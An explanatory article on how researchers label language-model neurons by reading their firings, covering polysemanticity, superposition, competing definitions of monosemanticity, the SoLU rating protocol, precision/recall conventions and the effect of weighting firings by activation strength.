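# Labelling neurons by hand: how people judge whether a neuron responds to one concept, and how the judgement misleads

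## Neurons, tokens and what it means to respond to a single concept

Labelling a neuron by hand is a method in interpretability research, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A person gathers passages of text on which one neuron in a language model is active, reads them, and decides whether a single concept accounts for them. If the passages all concern court cases, the person labels the neuron "law" and counts it as representing a single concept. Researchers have used these judgements to compare model designs and to argue that neurons are the wrong thing to study.

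### From text to firings

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens the model can read. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that researchers still use in many experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, while a rare word is split into several.

Inside the model each token becomes a list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates step by step. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers (also known as feedforward layers) work on each token's list separately, and the neurons are in these. In the simplest design, neuron $i$ takes the list $x$ for the current token and computes

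$$h_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ is a set of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that flattens most negative values to roughly zero. The number $h_i$ is the neuron's activation on that token, and its size is the magnitude. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer. Since attention has already mixed earlier text into $x$, the same token can produce quite different activations in different sentences.

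Here is an invented neuron on an invented sentence, with each word as one token:

| Token | On | Monday | the | court | fined | the | bank | and | its | lawyer | smiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

A neuron fires when its activation is clearly above zero, or above a stated threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, this neuron fires four times, on "Monday", "court", "fined" and "smiled", but not on "bank", where its activation is 0.2. Some threshold is necessary because neurons fluctuate a little even on inputs unrelated to one another, as *Learning from Emergence* (2023) points out. The same paper notes that the field has no agreed definition of an "activated" neuron, so researchers have to choose the threshold themselves.

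In many newer models, including Llama, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums together, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore treats each such neuron as two units, one for each sign.

### Neurons that respond to several things

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) cited convincing examples of monosemantic neurons in image classifiers, but could cite no work that rigorously showed one in a transformer, the design behind modern language models.

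In these cases, people cannot find a common theme, which does not quite prove that none exists. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, discuss a vision neuron that responds to cat heads, paws and the fronts of cars. They concede that they cannot rule out some deep commonality between a paw and a car, but they think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated things together.

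Why would training produce such neurons? The usual explanation is superposition: a layer represents more features, meaning separate properties of the input, than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in very small networks. Each network had to compress a list $x$ of $n$ features into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then rebuild the list:

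$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and column $W_i$ is the direction in the smaller space that represents feature $i$. In one set of runs, $n$ was 20 and $m$ was 5. When the features were always active, the network kept the five most important and ignored the other fifteen. When each feature was zero on most inputs, the network stored more than five, along directions that were not at right angles to each other. This causes interference, because one active feature makes others look slightly active. But rarely active features are seldom active at the same time, and the ReLU can remove small errors, so the network still does better overall by storing the extra features.

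A neuron is one axis of such a space. If the directions for citations, dialogue and Korean text all have a large component along that axis, the neuron fires for all three, and a person reading the text it fires on will see several themes.

Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four features A, B, C and D that never occur together. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts A's token perfectly and assigns equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition. They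 also trained real models with only one neuron active at a time and still found the neurons hard to interpret.

In a 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata suggests that much apparent polysemanticity comes from recursive generalisation across related patterns. If so, some of the themes that look unrelated to a rater are actually related. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) takes the essay as a motivation for studying neurons directly.

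For those who accept superposition, the natural remedy is to look for the feature directions instead of the neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active units, known as SAE features. It approximates the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of a layer as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

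where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active that feature is. Training penalises two things: the squared error of the reconstruction, and the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons and learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. A feature then needs a label just as a neuron does, and people label it in the same way, by reading text on which it is active.

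### Five meanings of "monosemantic"

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, finds five criteria in use for whether a neuron "responds to a single concept" and argues that they are related but not equivalent. Here is how each applies to the invented neuron, with "law" as the proposed concept.

1. **Coherent inputs.** The inputs on which the unit fires belong together. "Court" and "fined" do; "Monday" and "smiled" are a problem.
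2. **Reliable detection.** The unit picks up the concept when the concept is there. The neuron gives 0.0 on "lawyer", which is a miss.
3. **A short description.** Somebody can state in a few words what the unit responds to.
4. **A single causal role.** The unit does one job in the model's computation. It might, for instance, make legal vocabulary more likely in the text that follows.
5. **No useful further split.** Breaking the unit into smaller components would not explain the model any better.

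Units that pass one criterion and fail another are easy to construct. A neuron that fires only on the word "fined" has coherent inputs but is a very poor detector of law. A neuron that fires on legal terms and Korean text has a short description but is polysemantic. A unit that counted how often some internal step had run could have a single causal role, even though the text on which it fired might look random.

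*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* sorts the criteria by their role. Some provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic. Others describe properties that make a unit easy for humans to understand, which is desirable but distinct from monosemanticity. (Coherent inputs and reliable detection fit most naturally in the first group, and a short description in the second.) It argues that only the last two criteria on the list constitute monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to one causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

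Whether a neuron responds to a single concept depends on how narrowly concepts are defined. "Law", "criminal law" and "fines" are all concepts, and a neuron that is monosemantic for "law" responds to several concepts if each is as narrow as "fines". *Learning from Emergence* makes a related complaint that the older literature had no common list of features for judging whether a neuron was monosemantic, since one study used about 100 features and another up to 100,000.

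Not everyone has adopted the stricter usage. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) still define monosemanticity by whether the inputs with a sufficiently large activation share a coherent semantic property, and they set further conditions for causal use. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) requires that a unit's activation reliably correspond to a specific semantic pattern, which is closer to detection. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but a researcher who has shown only that the inputs are coherent and writes "monosemantic" may leave readers believing something about the model's computation that nobody has checked.

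### Which criteria a reader of firings can check

Someone who reads a neuron's firings and looks for a common theme is checking the first criterion. The relevant quantity is the explained share of firings, which is the fraction that fit the proposed concept, or $P(\text{concept} \mid \text{firing})$. For the invented neuron, this share is two out of four.

Detection depends on a different quantity, the response rate: the fraction of the concept's occurrences on which the neuron fires, or $P(\text{firing} \mid \text{concept})$. The sentence contains three legal words and the neuron fires on two, so the rate is two out of three. Bayes' rule connects the two numbers:

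$$P(\text{firing} \mid \text{concept}) = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{firing}) \times \frac{P(\text{firing})}{P(\text{concept})}$$

A computer can count how often the neuron fires, but to find out how often the concept occurs, somebody has to look for legal words in text chosen without regard to the neuron's firing. A rater would notice that the neuron did not fire on "lawyer" here only because "court" brought the sentence into the collection. A sentence that mentions a lawyer but never makes the neuron fire would not reach the rater. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, reach a similar conclusion for SAEs by formal means: finding the units that represent a concept and finding the concept that describes a unit need not give matching answers.

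Reading a neuron's firings lets the rater write a short description, but it doesn't settle the third criterion, because a good description must also predict the neuron's behaviour on fresh text, and that takes another test. Reading firings is even less help with the two remaining criteria. A researcher has to change the activation and observe the model's output to find a causal role, and has to try some splits to show that none would help.

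The first criterion still has some value. A neuron whose firings have nothing in common is a poor candidate for a single variable in an account of the model. Coherent firings are easy-to-obtain evidence for the claim, but they are far from meeting the two conditions that would make it strictly true.

### Why neuron labels still matter

For some years, researchers dealt with polysemantic neurons in practice by labelling the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of a 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 randomly chosen SAE features with 100 randomly chosen neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. The neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still describes replacement networks such as SAEs as the dominant remedy.

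In January 2026, however, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, meaning that a circuit, the set of units that carries out a particular behaviour, need contain no more neurons than features. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked units by estimated influence on that preference, kept the top ones, and replaced each remaining unit's activation with its average. They also did the reverse, averaging out only the top units. Keeping only about 200 neurons preserved the preference nearly perfectly, and averaging out about 200 removed it nearly completely.

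Neurons did worse in earlier comparisons partly because many researchers used the outputs of the MLP layer, after a second set of weights has mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from these outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues suspect that the activations do better because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. They closed the rest of the gap by switching to a better method of estimating influence.

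A small circuit is not automatically a readable one. Each of those 200 neurons could help with agreement and also fire on a dozen unrelated things, and the experiment would come out the same. Labels are what turn a list of neurons into an explanation, as a second experiment in the same paper shows. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model used a circuit of 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 whose descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". (The descriptions came from an automatic system, not from human raters.)

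One neuron in the "say a capital" group was described, roughly, as firing on the word "is" when the text refers to state capitals. When Arora and colleagues scaled its activation, the model's top answer changed from the capital to the state in a majority of 50 such questions. The description identifies where in the text the neuron fires, but the neuron's causal role concerns the word that comes next. The two are consistent here, but a person who saw only the firings would have had to guess the causal role. They list better descriptions among the things their approach still needs.

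Other work from 2026 suggests the same. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate an MLP layer's computation using rarely active units. Many of the learned features were near copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, these copies accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity, and the share rose with model size. The same paper also finds that neurons are polysemantic over their broader range of activations, so it does not show that neurons generally respond to a single concept. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found neurons consistently less polysemantic in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a fraction of their parameters and have become the dominant design for large models.

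Using SAE features doesn't avoid the labelling problem either. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that some looked monosemantic on existing measures. But in those SAEs, the most dominant features (those with the largest share of total activation) were systematically harder to interpret than the rest.

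## How a person labels a neuron from its firings

*Softmax Linear Units* shows the procedure in detail. Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested whether a change to a language model's design made its neurons easier to understand. They had to judge hundreds of neurons, and judging each one carefully is slow. Another group used two papers and seven lines of evidence to show that a handful of neurons in a vision model detect curves. Elhage and colleagues instead allowed one to two minutes per neuron, or about 11 to 22 hours of reading for their 660 neurons.

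### What the rater sees and decides

SoLU (softmax linear unit) replaces the usual function $\sigma$ in an MLP layer with $x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$, which scales each neuron's input by how large it is relative to the other neurons' inputs in the layer. Strong neurons therefore suppress weak ones. For example, inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). SoLU is intended to make training give a feature its own neuron instead of spreading it over many.

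By itself, the change made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales the layer's activations as a whole to a standard size. The raters looked at the activations before this rescaling.

For each neuron, the procedure went like this:

1. A neuron comes up at random, either from a SoLU model or from an ordinary model of the same size (the baseline).
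2. The rater gets a set of text snippets, typically 20, each a few paragraphs long. They include tokens on which the neuron fires heavily.
3. Red highlighting marks the firings, and the shade depends on the magnitude.
4. The rater skims the snippets for one to two minutes, looking for a common theme.
5. If a single rule or category explains at least 80% of the strongest firings, the rater marks the neuron INTERPRETABLE. Otherwise the rater marks it NOT INTERPRETABLE.

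The instructions gave the word "apple" and any phrase relating to music as examples of a rule or category. The second is much broader than the first, so a neuron that responds to one word and a neuron that responds to an entire subject get the same verdict.

The 80% threshold is also imprecise. The instruction gives no cut-off for "strongest", so the rater has to decide from the shading which firings count as strong. With a minute or two for 20 long snippets, the rater must be estimating the percentage more than counting. If each snippet contains exactly one strong firing, the neuron passes when 16 of the 20 fit the concept, and the other four can be anything. A neuron with a clear second concept, such as Korean text, would still pass if that concept made up no more than a fifth of the examples.

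### The raters and the blinding

Elhage and colleagues ran the experiment on models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, the largest of which had 50 billion parameters. At each size, the raters judged 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the baseline, 600 in all. SoLU models differ from the baseline in both the new function and the extra LayerNorm. To separate the effects of these two changes, Elhage and colleagues also trained a 16-layer model with only the extra LayerNorm. The raters judged 60 of its neurons, bringing the total to 660.

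Three of the paper's authors, Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei, rated the neurons. People who helped design a model have some reason to find patterns in it, so the raters saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each one belonged to.

This protects the comparison between the two designs, because a generous rater who can't tell them apart will be generous to both. It does nothing for the absolute level. If the raters were too easily satisfied, both percentages are too high, and nothing in the experiment would reveal it. (One of the three did apply a stricter standard than the others.)

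### What they found

| Model size | Baseline | LayerNorm only | SoLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about halfway between (16 layers only) | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | – | 42% |

*Share of neurons that raters marked INTERPRETABLE.*

In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons by a factor of about 1.7. Results from the LayerNorm-only model suggest that the rescaling step provides part of this increase even without the new activation function.

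At 64 layers most of the gain disappears. With 60 neurons per model, 33% and 42% amount to 20 and 25 neurons. Elhage and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a person is less likely to recognise within two minutes. The neurons would then still be interpretable, but no longer easily. That fits their informal impression of the 64-layer model, but it doesn't quite fit the baseline result, which hardly changed even though those neurons should also have become harder to read. Perhaps the baseline neurons that pass are mostly simple ones at any model size. They also suggest that something about very deep models, or about how training proceeds in them, may weaken the effect of SoLU itself. The verdicts can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because a NOT INTERPRETABLE mark can mean either that the neuron has no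 single theme or that the rater ran out of time.

### What the 80% rule measures

Let $F$ be the set of tokens in some text on which the neuron fires, and $C$ the set of tokens that fit the proposed concept. In these terms,

$$\text{explained share of firings} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{response rate} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|C|}$$

Now let $S$ be the strongest firings, a subset of $F$. The SoLU raters marked a neuron INTERPRETABLE if they could find some concept for which

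$$\frac{|S \cap C|}{|S|} \geq 0.8$$

This is the explained share, with $S$ in place of $F$. The response rate doesn't come into it, and neither do the weaker firings.

Whether the invented "law" neuron passes depends on whether the rater counts weak firings. If the rater counts only the strong firings, on "court" (6.2) and "fined" (4.1), the explained share is 100% and the neuron passes. If the rater also counts the weak firings on "Monday" and "smiled", the share falls to 50% and the neuron fails. The neuron does not fire on "lawyer", but this doesn't affect the share in either case.

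Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, analyse a close relative of this procedure, in which researchers show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether a given label fits them. Let $a$ be a list with a 1 for each input that counts as highly activating and a 0 for every other input, and let $c$ be a list with a 1 for each input that most raters think contains the concept. The score is

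$$\frac{a \cdot c}{\lVert a \rVert_1}$$

where the top counts the inputs that have a 1 in both lists and the bottom counts the highly activating ones. Wherever $a$ is 0, the value of $c$ drops out. So nobody has to label those inputs, which is what makes the procedure cheap.

It also means that the score doesn't distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose correct label is "pet". It fires on images of two dogs and a cat, but not on images of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

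| Label | Explained share of firings | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

At a threshold of 80%, "dog" and "cat" fail, while "pet" and "animal" both pass with 100%. To choose between "pet" and "animal", a person has to look at the images on which the neuron doesn't fire: the bear, the monkey and the flamingo.

Something similar can happen in a language model. Elhage and colleagues describe a neuron that appears to fire on numbers that count people and on no other numbers. A hurried rater might easily label it "numbers". Every firing would fit the label, so the explained share would be 100%, but the label would be wrong about every price, date and page number in the dataset. The rater might notice the mistake if one of the snippets contained an unshaded price.

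The SoLU raters had even more freedom, because they had to find a label that worked instead of testing one they were given. If "criminal law" covers only 60% of the strongest firings, "law" may cover 80%, and "public affairs" may cover all of them. Only the rater's own sense of what counts as a single category limits how broad the label can be.

### Earlier and later versions

The method is older than language models of this kind. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) used it on two image classifiers, one for scenes such as bedrooms and art galleries and one for objects. The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Zhou and colleagues chose naive raters because they expected them to be less biased. Each worker saw the 60 images that most strongly activated one unit, cropped to the region responsible.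 The worker named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple colours up to whole scenes. Zhou and colleagues also included three images with strongly negative scores, which the worker had to mark as misfits before submitting the task.

The workers marked individual images, so each unit got a percentage rather than the yes-or-no verdict used in SoLU. Zhou and colleagues kept the units above 75%, around 60% of the units in each layer. For the units that seemed to detect objects, they also compared where the units fired with the objects in a database of 8,220 fully annotated images. This comparison reveals cases where the object is present but the unit does not fire.

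In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a 16-layer language model trained on text from Wikipedia. They sampled 10 neurons per layer, 160 in all, and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs"). For each neuron, they kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. Graduate students in language processing then listed every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25 and classified each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a topic. Each neuron went to one student.

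The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns became more common in higher layers.

The 100% success rate is compatible with SoLU's 35% for ordinary models because the two rules are very different. Geva and colleagues required a pattern to appear in only three of 25 prefixes, or 12%, and a neuron could have as many patterns as the student could find. They chose three because a pattern would be unlikely to recur that often in randomly drawn sentences. Passing is therefore evidence that the neuron responds to something in particular, but a neuron that responds to four unrelated things passes as easily as one that responds to a single thing.

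They print one neuron's annotations in full, so both rules can be applied to the same data. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 end with the word "press". Four concern the press or the news, and three of those also end with "press". Three prefixes fit neither pattern. The student recorded both patterns, the first as shallow and the second as semantic. Under the SoLU rule, the neuron is interpretable because "the word *press*" explains 21 of the 25 prefixes, or 84%. But those 21 include players who press buttons, a wrestling move called the Gorilla press, and post-match press conferences. These are one concept only if a word counts as a concept. A rater following the SoLU instructions, which give "apple" as a model answer, would say that it does.

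Researchers still label units in this way. For *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Ye, Suzuki and colleagues sampled 50 units from each of four sources in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B: the plain MLP neurons, the same neurons with all but the strongest activations on each token set to zero, an SAE, and a transcoder. One author read the ten texts with the highest activations for each unit and judged the unit superficial (responding to a particular word or punctuation mark, for example), conceptual, or uninterpretable. The author judged all 200 units in shuffled order, without knowing which source each came from.

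| Source | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Neurons, strongest only | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 50 plain neurons, 14 were interpretable in some sense, compared with 15 SAE features. The transcoder had more interpretable units overall, mostly because it had more superficial ones. Splitting the interpretable units into two groups improves on the SoLU verdict because it separates a neuron for "the" from a neuron for a topic.

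Ye and colleagues also tested whether an annotator, after some practice on labelled examples, could guess which of four sources each unit came from. The annotator was right for 86% of the plain neurons, but accuracy for the other three sources was between 13% and 28%, where chance would give 25%. The annotator had recognised the plain neurons by the size and spread of their activations, without using the concepts. Hiding a unit's origin is therefore not always enough to blind a rater who can see magnitudes. Raters in the SoLU experiment saw magnitudes as shades of red, and SoLU changes how activations are spread, so they may have been able to guess more than the design intended. It is hard to say how much this affected their verdicts, if at all.

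### Precision and recall

The words "precision" and "recall" swap meanings between these studies, because a paper can treat either the neuron or the explanation as the predictor. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of actual positives that the predictor finds.

If the neuron is treated as the predictor, each firing counts as a prediction that the concept is present, so precision is the explained share of firings and recall is the response rate. The two names are swapped if the explanation is the predictor, because each occurrence of the concept then counts as a prediction that the neuron will fire.

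| Predictor | Explained share of firings | Response rate | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron or other unit | precision | recall | Zhou and colleagues; *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*; Klotz and colleagues |
| Explanation | recall | precision | Huang and colleagues; Oikarinen and colleagues |

Researchers currently use both conventions. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches the SAE features of image models to human-annotated attributes and treats the feature as the predictor. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats the explanation as the predictor. The survey by Oikarinen and colleagues uses "recall" for the percentage that Zhou and colleagues call "precision".

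Swapping precision and recall can reverse a conclusion. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, low precision with high recall points to a polysemantic neuron, or to one that represents something more general than the concept being tested. If the terms are swapped, the same phrase describes a neuron that is narrower than the concept, because nearly all its firings fit the concept but it doesn't fire on most of the concept's occurrences.

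Huang and colleagues tested 300 explanations that the language model GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, and reported a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. This means that the neurons fired on about 64% of the test cases that fitted the explanation, and that about half of the cases on which they fired did fit. A reader who assumed the other convention would swap the meanings of the two figures.

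The F1 score, which combines the two numbers, is safe from this, because it is the same whichever is which:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|F \cap C|}{|F| + |C|}$$

Weighted versions of the score change if the names precision and recall are swapped. Klotz and colleagues recommend a version that favours precision when choosing features, because they combine several features for each attribute, so no single feature has to cover all of it. With the names reversed, the same formula would favour features that cover the attribute broadly but have more firings that don't fit it.

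### Three objections, and the protocol's defence

Brian Huang argues in *Measuring Monosemanticity via Causal Scrubbing*, an undated project report, that the 80% procedure is biased in ways that limit confidence in a neuron that passes. (Jing Huang, who led the work on GPT-4's explanations above, is a different person.) He says that the raters do not rigorously account for activation magnitudes, and that they judge from a limited number of tokens, which make up a small fraction of GPT-2's vocabulary.

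Huang describes the rule as covering 80% of a neuron's firings, but the instruction concerned only the strongest ones, and the raters could see the magnitudes as shading. The objection still holds, because the rule doesn't weight firings by size. Among the strongest firings, one of 6.2 counts the same as one of 4.1, and firings the rater doesn't consider strong don't count at all. Huang's experiments used GPT-2, while Elhage and colleagues trained their own models. The vocabulary size may therefore differ, but the argument applies to any model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and a rater who reads 20 snippets.

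Huang also describes the verdict as "monosemantic", which was not the word on the raters' form. Elhage and colleagues first defined a neuron as interpretable if its activations reliably correspond to a coherent property of the input that somebody can put into words. They said they could not check this for hundreds of neurons, so they settled for asking whether a neuron suggests a plausible interpretation to a person who gives it a little attention, which they call "interpretable at first glance". They expected mistakes in both directions, with some plausible theories that would fail on closer study and some correct theories that nobody would spot in two minutes.

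They gave two reasons for measuring it anyway. They thought a first-glance judgement probably correlates with the result of a longer investigation. They also valued easy interpretability in its own right, because researchers who hope to reverse-engineer large groups of neurons cannot write two papers about each one.

This defence of the experiment is reasonable, but it answers Huang's objection by giving up the claim he attacks, so it does not support treating the 60% as a count of monosemantic neurons. The argument about easy interpretability is well supported because it relies only on what the raters did. The supposed correlation is an empirical question, and Elhage and colleagues have since added a note to the paper saying that they have become more pessimistic about it.

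## Ignoring how strongly the neuron fires

Huang's first objection, that raters do not rigorously account for magnitudes, covers two errors. One is judging the neuron only by its strong firings, which ignores how it behaves at lower activations. The other is giving every visible firing the same weight, whether its activation is 9 or 1.

The score for top examples that Oikarinen and colleagues analyse reduces every activation to a 1 or a 0, which drops the weak firings and makes all the strong ones equal.

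### Weighted and unweighted shares

The explained share of firings is unweighted, because it only counts firings. A magnitude-weighted version adds up their activations instead. If $h(t)$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $F$ is the set of firings and $C$ is the set of tokens that fit the concept, then

$$\text{weighted share} = \frac{\sum_{t \in F \cap C} h(t)}{\sum_{t \in F} h(t)}$$

(For neurons whose activations can be negative, the sums take absolute values.) Here are two invented neurons with ten firings each:

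| Neuron | Firings on the concept | Other firings | Unweighted share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6/10 = 60% | 43/47 = 91% |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 9, 9 | 8/10 = 80% | 16/34 = 47% |

With a threshold of 80%, neuron A fails by count and passes by weight, while neuron B does the opposite, so ignoring firing strength can make a rater too strict or too generous. Neuron B would also mislead a rater who looks only at the strongest firings, because those are the two that don't fit. The rater would probably name the neuron after them and miss the other eight.

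The gap between the two shares depends on a single ratio. Let $p$ be the unweighted share, and let $r$ be the average activation on the concept divided by the average activation on everything else. Then

$$\text{weighted share} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)}$$

which is larger than $p$ whenever $r$ is above 1. For neuron A, $r$ is about 7.2. For neuron B it is about 0.22.

Weighting also makes the choice of threshold less important. The invented "law" neuron had activations of 6.2 on "court", 4.1 on "fined", 0.8 on "Monday", 0.6 on "smiled" and 0.2 on "bank". With the firing threshold at 0.5, its unweighted share is 50% and its weighted share is 88%. If the threshold drops to 0.1, "bank" also counts as a firing, and the shares are 40% and 87%. If it rises to 1, both are 100%. The unweighted share therefore ranges from 40% to 100% depending on the threshold the researcher picks, while the weighted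 share ranges only from 87% to 100%.

Weighting by the square of the activation instead would lower neuron B's share from 47% to 16%, because squares favour extreme values even more. Extreme values can already cause problems in measures of this kind. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found models in which a few massive activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. The SAE features that rebuilt this direction dominated rankings of importance but differed between training runs. On average, 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. A weighted share has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because one firing of 500 outweighs a hundred firings of 4.

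### Many weak firings can outweigh a few strong ones

Weak firings can still dominate the total after weighting if there are enough of them. Suppose a neuron fires 100 times on court cases with an activation of 10, and 10,000 times on assorted other text with an activation of 1. The court cases contribute 1,000 to the total and the other text contributes 10,000. The weighted share for "court cases" is therefore 9%, which is higher than the unweighted 1% but still far too low to pass.

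A rater who reads the top 20 examples of this neuron sees 20 court cases. Court cases make up 100% of that sample with or without weighting by activation, so weighting doesn't help. Weighting corrects for ignoring how strongly the neuron fires, but not for reading only the top examples. Correcting for that requires sampling firings from the whole range of activations.

(With squared activations, the two groups in this example tie at 10,000 each. How much the weak firings matter can depend on the choice of weight, which is a reason to state it.)

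Real units can do well on this test. Bricken and colleagues examined an SAE feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. To judge how much the weak, mostly non-Arabic firings mattered, they plotted the distribution of activations with each one weighted by its size, a method they took from earlier work on vision neurons. Most of the total activation came from Arabic script.

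They chose this feature partly because a computer can recognise Arabic characters, so they could check every token without a rater. They also had a good reason to weight by activation. In their one-layer model, doubling a feature's activation roughly doubles its effect on the output scores, because the effect is linear apart from a rescaling step. For deeper models they offer only heuristic arguments that larger activations have larger effects, and they admit that these arguments are not watertight.

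### Weak firings in the SoLU experiment

All three SoLU raters passed about 60% of the SoLU neurons, but one passed only about 20% of the baseline neurons, while the other two passed about 40%. Elhage and colleagues discussed the difference after unblinding the data. They thought the rater who passed fewer neurons had a higher bar for interpretability and, in particular, was less willing to ignore small activations.

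By this rater's standard, SoLU tripled the share of interpretable neurons, whereas by the other raters' standards it increased the share by half. The stricter standard did not change the share of SoLU neurons that passed, perhaps because SoLU suppresses the weak activations that a strict rater would object to. Elhage and colleagues hesitate to infer much from this. Only one rater was stricter, and the explanation came from conversations rather than a test. Still, the raters' pass rates for ordinary neurons differed by a factor of two even though they all had the same written rule.

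The suppressed activations do not necessarily stop mattering to the model. The extra LayerNorm that follows SoLU cancels any overall change of scale:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\alpha x) = \mathrm{LN}(x) \quad \text{for } \alpha > 0$$

If a feature is spread across many neurons, SoLU shrinks all of its activations, and LayerNorm then enlarges them again. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the model uses this to "smuggle" such features through. They hypothesize that features aligned with single neurons dominate whenever they are present, and that spread-out features have a large effect only when the aligned ones are absent.

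They collected examples across a range of activation levels, before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more examples failed to fit the apparent concept after the LayerNorm than before it, especially among weak firings. One of them then hand-sorted around a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", above all when they describe body parts, by whether each example fitted this description. At low activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it.

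The sorting was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron, although Elhage and colleagues thought the effect was too striking to be caused by bias. If the effect holds more widely, it casts some doubt on the main result, because the raters saw each neuron's activations before the LayerNorm, and these would look cleaner than the activations the rest of the model receives after it.

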